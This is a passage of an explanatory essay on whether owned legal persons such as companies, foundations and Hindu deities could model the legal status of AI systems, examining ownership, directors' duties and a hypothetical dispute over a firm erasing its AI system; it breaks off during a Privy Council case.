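# Owned and managed entities with legal personality as models for the legal status of AI

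## What it means to be a legal person and what it means to be owned

A legal person is anything that has its own rights or duties under a legal system. Lawyers call human beings natural persons. Legal persons that are not human beings, such as companies, universities and states, are called juristic (or artificial) persons. Some legal systems also treat less familiar things as legal persons. Indian courts let a Hindu deity hold property and bring lawsuits, American admiralty courts hear claims against a ship by name, and New Zealand's parliament has declared the Whanganui River a legal person.

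Many of these entities have an owner or a manager. Shareholders own a company's shares, people manage a deity's temple and income, and a ship belongs to whoever bought it. This makes them natural models to consider for the legal status of an AI system, because a firm builds the system, runs it for profit and can delete it. It is not obvious that an entity can have an owner and be a legal person at the same time. It is also not obvious whether the combination would protect the AI system, if there is anything in it to protect, or just the firm that owns it.

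### Persons and things

The standard Western view divides the world into persons, who hold rights and duties, and things, which persons can own. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki, in *Legal Personhood* (2023), calls this the orthodox view and notes that lawyers disagree about what makes something a person. Some require any right or duty, some at least one of each, and some (especially in continental Europe) a general capacity to hold them. The choice matters in court. In 2014 a New York court refused to extend a legal person's rights to chimpanzees because chimpanzees cannot bear duties, a test that newborn babies would also fail.

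Scholars often trace the division between persons and things to Gaius, a Roman jurist who split his introduction to law into persons, things and actions. Kurki thinks this misreads Gaius, who put slaves under both persons and things and would hardly have done so if he thought the two categories excluded each other. The strict division came much later, from Renaissance scholars and then from Kant, Hegel and the German jurist Savigny, and John Austin brought it to English-speaking lawyers. The rule that nothing can be both a person and a thing is therefore a product of modern efforts to systematize law, and a legislature that departs from it isn't breaking with an ancient principle.

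The either-or also fits badly with cases on which most lawyers agree. In the American South before the Civil War, an enslaved person could not make an enforceable contract, yet courts could convict that person of a crime and hear the appeal. Animals raise a similar difficulty. Welfare statutes forbid cruelty to them, but whether this gives them rights depends on what a right is. Suppose Maria owes Ali money. On the will theory, Ali has a right because he can choose to demand payment or waive it. On the interest theory, he has a right because Maria's duty serves his interests. A pig cannot make that kind of choice, but it has an interest in not suffering, so on the interest theory a cruelty statute gives it a right. If having any right makes something a legal person, then every farm pig is already one, which hardly any lawyer believes.

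### A bundle of separable incidents

Kurki responds by giving up the single test and treating legal personhood as a bundle of "incidents", the lawyers' word for the separate rights, powers and liabilities that usually occur together. In his view, an entity must have a large share of these incidents to be a legal person, so it can hold one or two rights without being one.

| Incidents | What they cover | Infant | Adult of sound mind | Enslaved person, American South before 1861 |
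|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Protection of life, liberty and body; owning property; benefiting from contracts; immunity from ownership; being a party to a lawsuit; counting as the victim of a crime | Yes | Yes | Hardly any |
| Active | Using those rights without a representative, for instance by making a contract or deciding to sue | No | Yes | Hardly any |
| Onerous | Liability in criminal law, tort law and elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes, in criminal law |

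A baby can own a house, and someone can sue in the baby's name if a careless driver injures it, but the baby can't make decisions about either. Being the claimant is therefore a passive incident of legal personhood, while deciding to bring the claim is an active one. Kurki classes liability as an active incident because it normally makes sense to hold someone responsible only if they can act, but slavery shows that a legal system can impose liability on people while denying them nearly all the other incidents.

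An entity can also have some incidents of legal personhood without having others. Married women in common-law countries gained them piecemeal, and no single reform turned them from nonpersons into persons. For an entity with an owner, the most relevant incident is immunity from ownership. Kurki counts it as one incident among several and defines a thing as whatever people can own, so on his account an entity can be partly a person and partly a thing. It can also be neither, like the medieval outlaw in England or Sweden, who lost the protection of the law but whom nobody could own.

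Kurki admits that the bundle theory is vaguer than the orthodox view, which draws a fairly clear line between legal persons and everything else. The legal scholar Raffael Fasel has tried to repair the simpler orthodox definition by saying that a legal person is whatever holds fundamental rights, not just any right. This solves the problem of the pig but helps little with companies, which are legal persons even though they have no fundamental rights in most of Europe. Much of *The Bundle or Cluster Theory of Legal Personhood*, a review of Kurki's earlier book on the subject, concerns nonpersons who have some rights, and these are the cases that best justify the bundle theory's added complexity.

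### Whether the law can make a person of anything

An entity must meet a controversial condition to hold the bundle. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of that earlier book, Kurki (2019) holds that idols and bodies of water are not legal persons, even if a legislature or court declares that they are.

Kurki's argument starts from the passive incidents, which are mostly claim-rights, meaning rights that somebody else has a duty to respect. He accepts the interest theory, on which people can owe a duty to something only if it has interests that the duty serves. Something has interests in this sense only if it has what he calls ultimate value, so that its good counts for its own sake and not because of what it does for others. A stone idol has no such good, and on his view neither does a river. Priests can have duties concerning the idol, as museum guards have duties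 concerning a painting, but nobody can owe the idol anything. Idols and rivers cannot hold the active incidents either, because they cannot form intentions or understand contracts. Companies qualify because groups of people pursue shared projects through them, and Kurki leaves room for AI systems that can handle legal transactions competently.

A natural objection is that courts and parliaments have declared idols and rivers to be persons, and that their decisions make law. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales, writing about AI, say that something is a legal person once a legal authority decides that it is, for whatever reason. John Salmond's *Jurisprudence*, the English-language classic on the subject, allowed that the law could give personality even to a purely imaginary being. The Finnish legal theorist Raimo Siltala explains how this can work in practice. A holy book or a sacred rock cannot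 speak, but a priest or guardian can speak for it, and he argues that creating such an office is enough to make it a legal person.

Kurki replies that there are some limits to what a parliament can make a legal person, so the argument is about where they lie. He gives the example of the particular sip of coffee he took at 5.35pm on 26 June 2022. It is hard to say what a statute making that sip a legal person would mean. He does not deny that statutes about rivers are valid law, but he claims that a valid law may need a different explanation from the one its wording suggests. He borrows an example from the jurist Hans Kelsen, of a German rule under which a buyer who fails to return goods in time counts as having accepted them. A judge can apply that rule without believing that the buyer accepted anything. In the same way, a judge may have to reason as if the idol had a will, while a scholar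 describing the arrangement from outside can still say that no will exists and that the priests are running something more like a foundation.

Advocates for nature think Kurki dismisses rivers too quickly. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Can Nature Have Rights?* (2022), published by an association of constitutional lawyers, compares the campaign for nature's rights to abolitionism and women's suffrage, which turned people from property into rights-holders. A 2025 conference paper, *Legal Personhood and Agency in the Age of the Rights of Nature*, aims to challenge Kurki's exclusion of rivers directly, and notes that legal personality gives lawyers something to which they can attach property rights or a right to restoration. Boot's *Rights of Nature* (2026), by contrast, agrees with Kurki that rivers, mountains and ecosystems are not the sorts of things that can hold rights.

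The comparison with abolition seems weak. Slavery made enslaved people's lives worse, whatever the law called them, but the two sides dispute whether a river has a life that can be made worse. Kurki's argument is not neutral, however, because it depends on a secular view of what rivers and idols are. He concedes that someone who accepts the Māori understanding of the Whanganui as a living whole would probably have good reason to call it a legal person. Nor would a court overturn a judgment in a deity's favour because of his argument. The wide sense of "legal person", given at the start, is more useful for comparing idols, ships and companies. Kurki's objection is still a reason to ask whether each of these legal persons is a being that can benefit.

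### Welfare interests and assigned purposes

An entity's "interests" can mean either its welfare interests or its assigned purpose. A being has welfare interests if its life can go better or worse for it. An assigned purpose is an aim that the law gives an entity, whether or not anything matters to that entity. A child, for example, has a welfare interest in not being in pain. A foundation set up to run lifeboats has an assigned purpose. If its trustees spend its money on themselves, they defeat that purpose at the expense of the sailors and donors, but the foundation itself does not suffer.

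The philosopher Christine Korsgaard draws a similar distinction between two senses of "good for". Petrol is good for a car because it helps the car do what people built it to do. Food likewise helps a dog function, but a dog, unlike a car, has a point of view and experiences its own condition as good or bad. Plants are a harder case. Some environmental philosophers hold that every organism has a good of its own because it works to keep itself going. But flames and hurricanes also keep themselves going, and people don't generally think they have interests that deserve respect.

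A single being can have both an assigned purpose and an interest in its own welfare, and the two can conflict. A guide dog, for example, may be old and tired when its owner still needs to get to work. This is the case to worry about for AI, because a legal form can protect an assigned purpose very well and leave a welfare interest with no protection. For example, if an AI system's purpose is to make money for a firm and deleting the system saves money, a manager who deletes it is doing the job properly.

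### What an owner has

Ownership comes apart in much the same way as personhood does. The usual starting point is a 1961 essay called "Ownership" by A. M. Honoré, who, as Hodgson (2012) records in his *Editorial introduction to 'Ownership' by A. M. Honoré (1961)*, later held the Regius chair of civil law at Oxford. Honoré listed eleven standard incidents of full ownership. Four parts of his account matter most here:

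- **use**, which covers the owner's personal enjoyment of the thing and sits next to a right to manage it by deciding who else may use it and how;
- **income**, the right to what the thing earns, such as the rent from a house;
- **sale**, the power to transfer the thing to somebody else;
- **destruction**, the liberty to consume the thing, waste it or destroy it.

Honoré grouped the rights to sell and destroy a thing under a single right to its capital. His list also includes burdens of ownership, such as the owner's duty not to use the thing to harm others and the fact that creditors can have it seized to pay the owner's debts.

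An owner can lack one of the rights that usually come with ownership and still be the owner. Someone who lets a flat gives up the use of it but keeps the rent. In many countries the owner of a listed historic building can live in it, let it and sell it, but may not knock it down. Legislatures imposed this limit without making the building a legal person or assuming that it cares what happens to it.

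Some theorists, including James Penner, reject the view that ownership is a bundle of rights. Penner has argued since the 1990s that property is a single right protecting a single interest, and that lawyers see a bundle only because they look too closely at the details. Even if he is right about the concept, a court still has to decide who holds which rights when two parties claim the same thing, so Honoré's list remains useful.

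Comparing the list with Kurki's table shows where ownership and personhood conflict. An owner's right to use and sell a thing is compatible with several of the passive incidents of personhood; a legal system could let an owned being appear in court, for example. But the liberty to destroy the thing is incompatible with legal protection of the being's life. The right to income only partly conflicts with personhood, because the being couldn't keep its own earnings but could still own property from elsewhere, such as a gift. Whether an entity can be both owned and a person therefore depends on which incidents of ownership the owner gives up.

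### Five questions and one dispute

A guardian shows how the parts fit together when a legal person cannot act for itself. Say that a baby called Lauri inherits some money and Maria is his guardian (the names are Kurki's). Lauri owns the money, Maria signs the papers, and she must manage the money for his benefit. If she spends it on herself she wrongs him, and a court can make her answer for it. The arrangement works because Lauri has welfare interests and because somebody other than Maria can check on her. With idols, ships and companies one or both of those conditions may fail, and five questions help to find out which:

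1. What exactly does someone own, and who owns it?
2. Who speaks for the entity, and who appoints that speaker?
3. Whose benefit must the speaker serve?
4. Who can enforce that duty?
5. Who can end the entity?

The fourth is the easiest to neglect. A statute can require a manager to act for an entity's benefit, but the requirement may have very little effect if the only person entitled to complain is the manager or the owner who appointed the manager.

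An invented case, the deletion dispute, helps test the answers. A firm owns an AI system that earned it 2 million dollars last year, and it plans to erase every copy of the system to save storage costs. The case assumes that the system has welfare interests, so that erasure could be bad for the system as well as for the people who liked using it. This is a large assumption, and many people would reject it. The questions are who keeps the 2 million dollars and whether anyone can stop the erasure.

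If the system is only property, the firm keeps the money, because the income from a thing belongs to its owner, and it may erase the system, because an owner may destroy what it owns. A customer with a contract for the service, a bank that holds the system as security for a loan, or a judge who has ordered the firm to preserve it as evidence might still stop the erasure. But the customer and the bank would be protecting their own money, the judge would be protecting a trial, and none of them would need to consider what erasure means for the system. A simple cruelty law might not help either. Kurki imagines a Robot Welfare Act that bans gratuitous cruelty to household robots, which could give the robots rights while leaving them property. Under such an act, the firm's lawyers could probably still win by arguing that a quick deletion to cut the storage bill is neither cruel nor gratuitous.

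## Corporations: shareholders own shares and the company owns the assets

A company is the most familiar legal person that has an owner. It holds property, makes contracts and sues in its own name, while investors buy and sell it. This suggests that a legal person can be owned, but how far this is true depends on what the investors own. English judges mostly answered that question in cases about a boot business, a stock of timber and an aircraft maker.

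### What a shareholder does not own

Aron Salomon made boots in the East End of London and owned the business himself until 1892, when he sold it to a new company, A. Salomon and Company, Limited. The statute required at least seven members, so he took 20,001 of the 20,007 shares, and his wife and five of his children took one each. The company also owed him £10,000 on debentures, which are loans secured on a company's assets. The company failed within about a year. Its remaining assets went to the secured debt, and ordinary suppliers were left with nearly £8,000 in unpaid bills. The liquidator argued on their behalf that the company was just Salomon under another name and that Salomon should pay.

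Two lower courts agreed. Salomon, by then litigating as a pauper, made a final appeal to the House of Lords, which decided *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* in November 1896. Lord Halsbury thought that perhaps the only question was whether the company "was a company at all", and the Lords held that it was. Parliament required seven members and registration, and Salomon had met both requirements. It did not require the members to be strangers to one another or to hold equal stakes. The debts were therefore the company's, not Salomon's, although he had controlled everything it did.

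The same separation can hurt a shareholder. Mr Macaura owned the Killymoon estate in County Tyrone and sold its timber to a company for 42,000 shares, after which he and his nominees held every share. He insured the timber in his own name, and two weeks later it burned. The insurers refused to pay, and in 1925 the House of Lords backed them because the timber belonged to the company, not to Macaura. LawTeacher's *Macaura v Northern Assurance* (2018) quotes the central line of the judgment: "the corporator even if he holds all the shares is not the corporation". In 1987, the Supreme Court of Canada let Andreas Kosmopoulos, the sole shareholder of a leather goods company, recover under a policy in his own name. But the majority did so by allowing anyone who would lose money if a thing were damaged to insure it, not by deciding that he owned the leather.

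During the Second World War, the British government compulsorily bought the shares of the aircraft maker Short Brothers at their market price. The shareholders argued that the government was getting the whole business, so it should pay them the value of the whole business, divided among them. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Short v Treasury Commissioners* (1948) because "shareholders are not, in the eye of the law, part owners of the undertaking". They had owned shares, which are a form of intangible property. Lawyers still argue about what the case means for share prices, but that dispute doesn't affect the point about ownership. In *The Equal Value of Shares in Company*, Knuutinen (2005) says several commentators read the case as a ruling that a majority holding is worth more per share than a minority one, a reading he rejects.

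### A person towards its assets and a thing towards its shareholders

In *Persons, Things and Corporations*, the economist Katsuhito Iwai (1999) bases a general account of the corporation on this separation. A shareholder who takes a gadget from the company's factory is a thief, because the gadget belongs to the company. In his view, the shareholder owns part of the company itself. A sole trader's shop involves one ownership relation, between the trader and the stock, but a company involves two. The shareholders own the company as a thing, and the company owns the assets as a person.

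Iwai explains the arrangement by its benefit to outsiders. In a large partnership every partner is a party to every contract, so 50 partners dealing with 200 suppliers, lenders and customers have 10,000 relationships. When a partner dies or leaves, someone has to amend the contracts. If the investors form a company instead, there are only 250 relationships, one for each investor and one for each outsider, and the contracts continue when an investor sells their shares. Iwai notes that the Latin *persona* first meant an actor's mask, which showed the audience what part the actor was playing. On this account, a company is a legal person because the people who deal with it need a stable party to deal with, a reason that doesn't depend on any benefit to the company itself.

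Anyone who acquires more than half of a company's voting shares can direct its managers, and can usually sell its assets or dissolve it. The company still legally owns the assets, but Iwai thinks it has in practice become a thing rather than a person, subject to any rules that protect minority shareholders. He describes corporate raiders as people who make a living by taking control of companies in this way. They look for a company whose shares cost less than its assets are worth, borrow against those assets to buy the shares, and then sell the assets or replace the managers.

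At the other extreme, a company could own itself. Legislatures generally prevent a company from doing this directly by forbidding it to buy its own shares or by removing the votes from shares it has bought. Iwai points out that a group of companies can avoid these restrictions by owning each other's shares. If twelve companies each hold 5 per cent of the shares of the other eleven, the group holds 55 per cent of each company's shares, and no human shareholder can outvote it. Iwai considers a self-owning company the most complete person that company law can produce, although some scholars call it "ownerless". He admits that it would still need humans to act for it.

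Other writers say that shareholders don't own the company at all, only a bundle of rights against it. Kay (1998), in *I own my umbrella*, uses Honoré's eleven incidents of ownership to test whether shareholders own a company. He owns his umbrella in all eleven ways, and the shareholders of BT, the British telephone company, own their shares just as fully. But they may not enter BT's telephone exchanges or use its services on better terms than other customers, they don't answer for harm it does, and their creditors cannot seize its equipment. Kay finds that their relationship to BT itself passes two of the eleven tests, three in part, and fails six. He concludes that nobody owns BT, just as nobody owns the Thames.

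Ireland (1999), in *Company Law and the Myth of Shareholder Ownership*, supports this with history. A share fits no ordinary legal category, and a shareholder is hard to distinguish in economic terms from a lender to the company. Ireland traces the sharp legal distinction between them to the medieval ban on usury. The Church forbade lenders to charge for a loan, but Thomas Aquinas reasoned that a man who put money into a partnership still owned it and bore the risk of losing it, so he could rightly take part of the profit as coming from his own property. The language of ownership has survived, although the investor in a modern public company has little to do with running it.

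The two sides are closer than they sound, because Iwai himself describes a share as a bundle of rights to participate and to be paid. Kay's result also depends on his example. BT had hundreds of thousands of shareholders, none of whom could do much alone. A parent company that holds every share in a subsidiary cannot simply take the subsidiary's machines, but it appoints the directors who decide who may use them. It can also have the profits paid out as dividends, sell the shares, have the subsidiary sell its assets, or wind the subsidiary up. With one more formal step, it can therefore get nearly everything on Honoré's list, provided that the subsidiary's creditors are safe. For such a subsidiary, which is the likely model for an AI system whose developer wants to keep control, "thing" seems the more accurate description.

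### Three theories of what a company is

Lawyers have long disagreed about what, if anything, lies behind a company's legal personality. On the fiction theory, which goes back to Pope Innocent IV and was developed by Savigny, the company is distinct from its members but is a person only because the state treats it as one. US Chief Justice John Marshall gave this idea its best-known English wording in 1819, when he called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible". On the aggregate theory, a company is shorthand for its members and their agreements. Many economists now express this view by calling the firm a "nexus of contracts". Iwai objects that a nexus cannot make a contract. When something happens that no contract covers, somebody has to hold the remaining rights over the assets and bear the remaining duties.

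According to real entity theory, a firm has its own aims and way of working, which outlast the people in it, and the law recognises something that already exists. Some older versions also held that the firm has a will. *Real Entity Theory Without Metaphysics* (Micheler and Chim, 2025) defends a more modest version. It distinguishes the organisation, a social entity with its own structures, from the company, the legal vehicle that the organisation uses. It accepts that companies act through human beings and exist only because a statute lets people register them.

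None of these theories has settled many cases. The philosopher John Dewey complained in 1926 that lawyers had used each of them to support opposite conclusions. *Artificially Intelligent Persons* (Banteka, 2021), which examines American decisions from 1809 onwards, found that judges had given disparate grounds for treating artificial entities as persons. Even the real entity theory makes only a modest claim, which limits any argument from companies to AI systems. A firm's routines and aims may survive the replacement of every employee, but that gives the firm at most an assigned purpose, not a welfare interest. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) adds that companies are groups of human beings to whom corporate decisions can be traced, whereas an AI system is an artefact.

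### Keeping two sets of creditors apart

A company's legal personality matters in practice when the company or a shareholder cannot pay their debts. The law separates the company's assets from each shareholder's private assets, which *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, a 2000 article by Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, calls asset partitioning. One rule protects the company's assets from shareholders' private creditors. Another, limited liability, protects shareholders' private assets from the company's creditors, so investors lose at most what they put in.

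Suppose Nora runs a sawmill. In the first situation, the sawmill has assets of £500,000 and debts of £400,000, but Nora has gambled and has private assets of £200,000 and private debts of £350,000. In the second, Nora has lived carefully but the sawmill has failed. It has assets of £100,000 and debts of £400,000, while she has private assets of £200,000 and private debts of £50,000. The table shows the outcome in each situation if she runs the sawmill as a sole trader, with business and private assets and debts in one pool, and if she runs it through a company in which she holds all the shares. It leaves out secured loans, legal costs and the belongings a bankrupt person may keep.

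| Situation | Form of business | Sawmill's creditors receive | Private creditors receive | Nora keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora has gambled | Sole trader | £373,000 of £400,000 | £327,000 of £350,000 | Nothing |
| Nora has gambled | Company | £400,000 of £400,000 | £300,000 of £350,000 | Nothing |
| The sawmill has failed | Sole trader | £267,000 of £400,000 | £33,000 of £50,000 | Nothing |
| The sawmill has failed | Company | £100,000 of £400,000 | £50,000 of £50,000 | £150,000 |

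If Nora runs up gambling debts, the company's creditors are still paid first from the sawmill's assets. Her private creditors can take her private assets and the value of her shares, which is the remaining £100,000. A log supplier can therefore deal with the company without checking her private debts. If the sawmill fails, the company's creditors share the £100,000 left in the company but cannot take her house.

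Limited liability is the better known of the two rules, but Hansmann and Kraakman thought that only law could supply the other. Nora could get fairly close to limited liability by writing into each order for logs that the supplier may claim only against the sawmill's assets, although this would not bind people the sawmill injures, because they never agreed to any terms. To protect the suppliers from her private creditors, she would need the agreement of everyone who might ever lend her money, and the suppliers would have no way to check that she had got it.

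Iwai, by contrast, calls limited liability and legal personality two sides of the same coin, since if the company's assets aren't the shareholder's, then the shareholder's assets aren't the company's either. But unlimited companies exist. English businesses could register as companies from 1844, and Parliament gave them limited liability only in 1855. Iwai describes an unlimited company as an ordinary one whose shareholders have also pledged their private assets as security. Even on that description, a legislature can create the legal person and still make the owners pay its debts. This option would matter to anyone who feared that a firm would give its AI system legal personality to escape liability for what the system does.

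Judges can also disregard the partition, a step lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Chesterman describes this as a remedy for companies that people use to commit fraud or injustice. In an English case from 1933, a former managing director who had promised not to take his old firm's customers set up a company to take them for him. The court issued an order against both him and the company. The UK Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine, and in 2013 Lord Sumption confined it to people who use a company to avoid an obligation they already have. Controlling a company, or arranging for it to bear future risks, isn't enough. Piercing can hold the people behind a company to its obligations, or the company to theirs. The 1933 order bound a company because of a promise made by the man behind it, and some American courts let an owner's creditors reach the assets of the owner's company.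 Either way, piercing helps outsiders with claims and doesn't protect a company from its owner.

### Whose interests are the company's interests

Directors manage a company, and they owe their main duties to the company, not to individual shareholders. In Britain, though, a solvent company's interests are mostly those of its shareholders, because legislation requires directors to promote its success "for the benefit of its members as a whole", meaning the shareholders, with some regard to employees, suppliers and the environment. *What is a Business Corporation?* (Iwai, 2025) discusses a 1991 survey by Masaru Yoshimori in which American and British managers thought a company belonged solely to its shareholders, while Japanese, German and French managers did not.

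Delaware, where many large American companies have their legal home, has applied this idea very strictly to subsidiaries. In the 1980s Panhandle Eastern, a gas pipeline group, decided to make its wholly owned subsidiary Anadarko Petroleum independent by distributing Anadarko's shares to Panhandle's own shareholders. Shortly before the distribution, Anadarko's board approved changes to its gas contracts that favoured Panhandle. Once independent, Anadarko sued. In *Anadarko v Panhandle* (1988) the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. The directors owed nothing to the people about to receive Anadarko's shares, because those people didn't own them yet, and Anadarko had no interest of its own for the directors to weigh against Panhandle's.

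English law often reaches a similar result through shareholder approval. If all the shareholders of a solvent company approve a decision by its directors, the company generally cannot sue the directors for it later, even if the decision was bad. The Court of Appeal applied this rule in 1983 in *Multinational Gas*, a case about three oil companies' joint venture, which had failed after buying and chartering tankers. The liquidator claimed that the directors had been careless, but lost because the three shareholders had approved the decisions while the company was still solvent. There are exceptions, such as payments to shareholders that company law forbids. Still, the approval that prevents a claim usually comes from the owners, who may also have gained from the decision.

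The rule changes when the company might not be able to pay its debts. In May 2009 the directors of AWA, a British company, paid a dividend of 135 million euros to its sole shareholder, the French group Sequana. AWA was solvent, but it had to pay part of the cost of cleaning up a polluted river in Wisconsin, and nobody knew how large the bill would be. AWA went into insolvent administration in 2018. BTI, which had taken over AWA's legal claims, argued that the directors should have considered AWA's creditors because there was a real risk of insolvency when they paid the dividend.

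In *BTI v Sequana* (2022) the UK Supreme Court accepted that creditors' interests can become part of the company's interests, but held that a real risk of insolvency is not enough to bring this about. Directors must take creditors into account once the company is insolvent or on the verge of it, or once a formal insolvency is probable. Creditors' interests carry more weight as the company's position worsens, and they come first when an insolvent liquidation is inevitable. Once the duty arises, shareholders can't forgive a breach of it. BTI's claim for breach of this duty failed because AWA, the company in the case, had not reached that point in 2009, but BTI had already won a separate claim under a statute against putting assets beyond creditors' reach.

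In *Sequana*, the judges reasoned that as a company approaches insolvency, its creditors replace its shareholders as the people who gain or lose from what the directors do next. On this reasoning, "the interests of the company" refers to the interests of different people at different times, and not to a welfare interest of the company itself.

Shareholders can end a company without giving a reason or showing that the company would be better off. The holders of all the voting stock in a Delaware corporation can dissolve it by written consent, without a board vote. In England, the directors of a solvent company declare that it can pay its debts in full within a year, and shareholders with three quarters of the votes pass a resolution to wind it up. The company then pays its creditors and distributes the rest to the shareholders. A guardian such as Maria has no comparable power over Lauri.

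### A juristic person with no owner

Companies have shareholders because investors want a return, but a legal person can exist without shareholders. A civil-law foundation is a legal person that holds property for a stated purpose and has no shareholders or members. The founder gives it money and writes the purpose into its deed, and a board runs it. Under Dutch law, that purpose cannot be to pay money to the founder or the board. A foundation can also own companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls the drug company of the same name through a holding company, and nobody owns the foundation. Martin Wolff, a German-born jurist whom Iwai cites, thought that a company that owned itself would resemble this kind of entity.

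A foundation has no shareholders, so nobody can forgive the managers or vote to take the money out. Nobody has a financial reason to monitor the managers either, so legislatures have had to appoint someone to do it. German foundations answer to a state authority, which can intervene if the board ignores the deed. In the Netherlands, a public prosecutor or an interested party can ask a court to dismiss a board member. A German foundation usually ends only when its purpose has become permanently impossible or when the conditions its deed sets for ending it have been met, and the authority has a part in the decision. A foundation is therefore much better protected than a subsidiary, both in who can enforce the managers' duty and in who can end the entity.

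A foundation protects whatever lawful purpose it is assigned. If an AI system had the legal form of a foundation for translating medical leaflets, its board would have to keep the leaflets translated, and could replace the system with a cheaper translator if that served the purpose better. A founder who cared about the system would do better to make it the beneficiary, with a deed that requires the board to keep it running and spend money for its good. The foundation might still own the system as property, but it would have a duty to look after it. It is uncertain whether an official would register such a deed. German lawyers generally reject foundations whose only purpose is to preserve their own assets, and a foundation that exists to maintain software it owns might look like one, unless the official accepted that the software could benefit.

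### The deletion dispute in a wholly owned subsidiary

The firm in the deletion dispute could move its AI system into a subsidiary. This would change little for the system, which would become the subsidiary's asset instead of the firm's. A more interesting option is a statute that treats the system itself as a company, with the firm holding all the shares and appointing the directors.

The 2 million dollars would then initially belong to the system. The firm could not treat the money as its own, just as Macaura could not insure the company's timber as his own. The firm's creditors could not normally seize the money directly either. But the firm could lawfully take it out. If the system owed 300,000 dollars for electricity and computing, the directors would pay those bills, and the remaining 1.7 million could go to the firm as a dividend or on dissolution.

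The firm could also erase the system. Under *Anadarko*, directors who erased it to save the firm money would be serving the party to whom they owe their duties, and in England the firm could approve the decision as sole shareholder. The electricity supplier could insist on payment but would have no complaint once paid. The system would formally have the right to sue, but directors chosen by the firm would decide whether it did. Replacing those directors with software would not help if the software had to serve the same shareholder.

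Debt could affect whether the system is erased. Suppose the system owed 3 million dollars and had only the 2 million it had earned. The directors would have to consider the creditors' interests, and if another firm offered 1.5 million for the system, erasing it would deprive the creditors of that money. They, or a liquidator acting for them, might well stop the erasure. If no buyer came forward and storage bills were reducing the 2 million, the same creditors would want the system switched off sooner. Their wishes would depend on the system's price and not on its welfare interests.

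Giving 1 per cent of the shares to an independent trustee, with instructions to look after the system, would add only limited protection, because a minority shareholder's protection is mostly financial. The subsidiary would no longer be wholly owned, so its directors could not consider the firm alone, and the trustee could sue if the firm treated the minority unfairly. But under Delaware law a parent with at least 90 per cent of a subsidiary's shares can merge the subsidiary into itself without the other shareholders' consent, and those shareholders can ask a court to set a fair price for their shares. The firm could therefore buy out the trustee and then erase the system.

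## Hindu deities: property held by an idol and managed by people

Like a foundation, a Hindu deity can hold property without having shareholders. For many centuries worshippers in India have given deities land, houses, jewels and money, and Indian courts treat these gifts as the deity's property. A human manager, called a shebait in Bengal, looks after the property and the worship. Because the deity cannot speak, judges have had to decide what the manager may do with its property and who can object if he misuses it.

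### How gifts to a god became the god's property

Older Sanskrit texts do not treat a god as an ordinary owner. Sabara Swami, an early commentator on ritual, thought the phrase "village of the gods" was figurative, since an owner uses a thing as he likes and a god doesn't use a village. Medhatithi, a commentator on the law code of Manu, took "property of the gods" to mean whatever people had given up for sacrifice. These texts explain what the donor loses but are less clear about who can stop a priest from taking the land.

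British judges in India treated the deity as the owner. In 1887 the High Court in Bombay decided a dispute over the temple at Dakor in Gujarat, where temple servants claimed the offerings as their own. In *Yogendra Nath Naskar vs Commissioner Of Income-Tax, Calcutta*, Justice Ramaswami (1969) quotes the court's reasoning that a Hindu could endow a religious institution by stating a purpose and giving property to it, much as a Roman could create a foundation, without setting up an English trust. The property belonged to a juridical person that the idol symbolised, so the servants could not treat it as theirs.

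Accounts differ on how much of this the British invented. Govind (2022), in *The Hindu deity as juristic person*, claims that scholars agree the doctrine came from colonial courts and had no basis in earlier Hindu law. The Indian History Collective's *Temples Deities and the Law* quotes the historian Richard Davis, who calls the law a hybrid of Hindu, Roman, British and Muslim ideas. Davis's account seems to fit the Dakor judgment better, because the judges argued from both Hindu practice and Roman law. But Govind is right that they were settling rival private claims to temple wealth. They made the deity an owner to keep the money away from the people nearest to it, without needing to find that the deity could enjoy it.

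### What a shebait may do

Much of a shebait's work is personal service. In 1922 a Calcutta judge described the shebait or his priest sweeping the temple, replacing the previous day's flowers, offering food, changing the deity's clothes and putting it to rest, as a humble servant would look after the master of a house. The shebait also collects rents, pays taxes, repairs buildings and goes to court for the deity.

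In 1875 the Privy Council, the London court that heard final appeals from British India, held that a shebait needs at least as much power over the property as the manager of a child's inheritance. Such a manager could sell or mortgage land only in case of need or for the estate's benefit, and the same test applies to a shebait. He can sell a field to repair the temple roof but not to pay for his daughter's wedding. He also normally can't lease land permanently at a fixed rent, because even if the rent is fair at first, the deity would not receive any later increase. Judges have doubted whether a founder can forbid all sales, since a sale may one day be the only way to keep up the worship.

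The shebait owns neither the deity nor its land, but his office is a kind of property. Unless the founder arranged otherwise, the office passes to the founder's heirs, who can share it by taking turns. The office may come with pay and a right to live in the deity's house. A shebait who inherited the office generally keeps it until somebody proves misconduct, whereas a parent company can usually replace a subsidiary's directors at any time.

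A founder can also keep part of the benefit for the family. Lord Macmillan (1937), in *Iswari Bhubaneshwari Thakurani vs Brojo Nath Dey*, distinguished an absolute dedication, which gives the deity the property outright, from a partial one, under which the family keeps the property but must pay for the worship out of it. Creditors cannot seize property that has been genuinely dedicated, so some owners had pretended to give theirs to a god, and Macmillan wanted judges to examine any disputed deed closely.

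### The quarrel over the Mullick idol

The leading case on a deity's legal position arose from a family dispute over where an idol should be kept. Mutty Lal Mullick, a rich man in Calcutta, had consecrated the idol in his house. When he died in 1846, he left 600 rupees a month for its worship. He was survived by his widow and a two-year-old adopted son, Jadulal. Jadulal later built a prayer hall between two family houses, and in 1888 he signed a deed dedicating the hall to the idol. The deed barred anyone from removing the idol unless the family first provided another hall of at least the same value.

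After Jadulal's death his three sons divided the estate. Two got the houses beside the hall, and the second son, Pramatha, took money to build a house elsewhere. A court-ordered scheme gave each brother charge of the worship for a year in turn. Pramatha moved the idol to his own house for his year in 1911 and again in 1914. In 1917 his brother Pradyumna, who had since come of age, objected that the deed of 1888 forbade the move. The High Court in Calcutta ruled against Pramatha, and he appealed to the Privy Council. Lord Shaw gave its decision in *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925).

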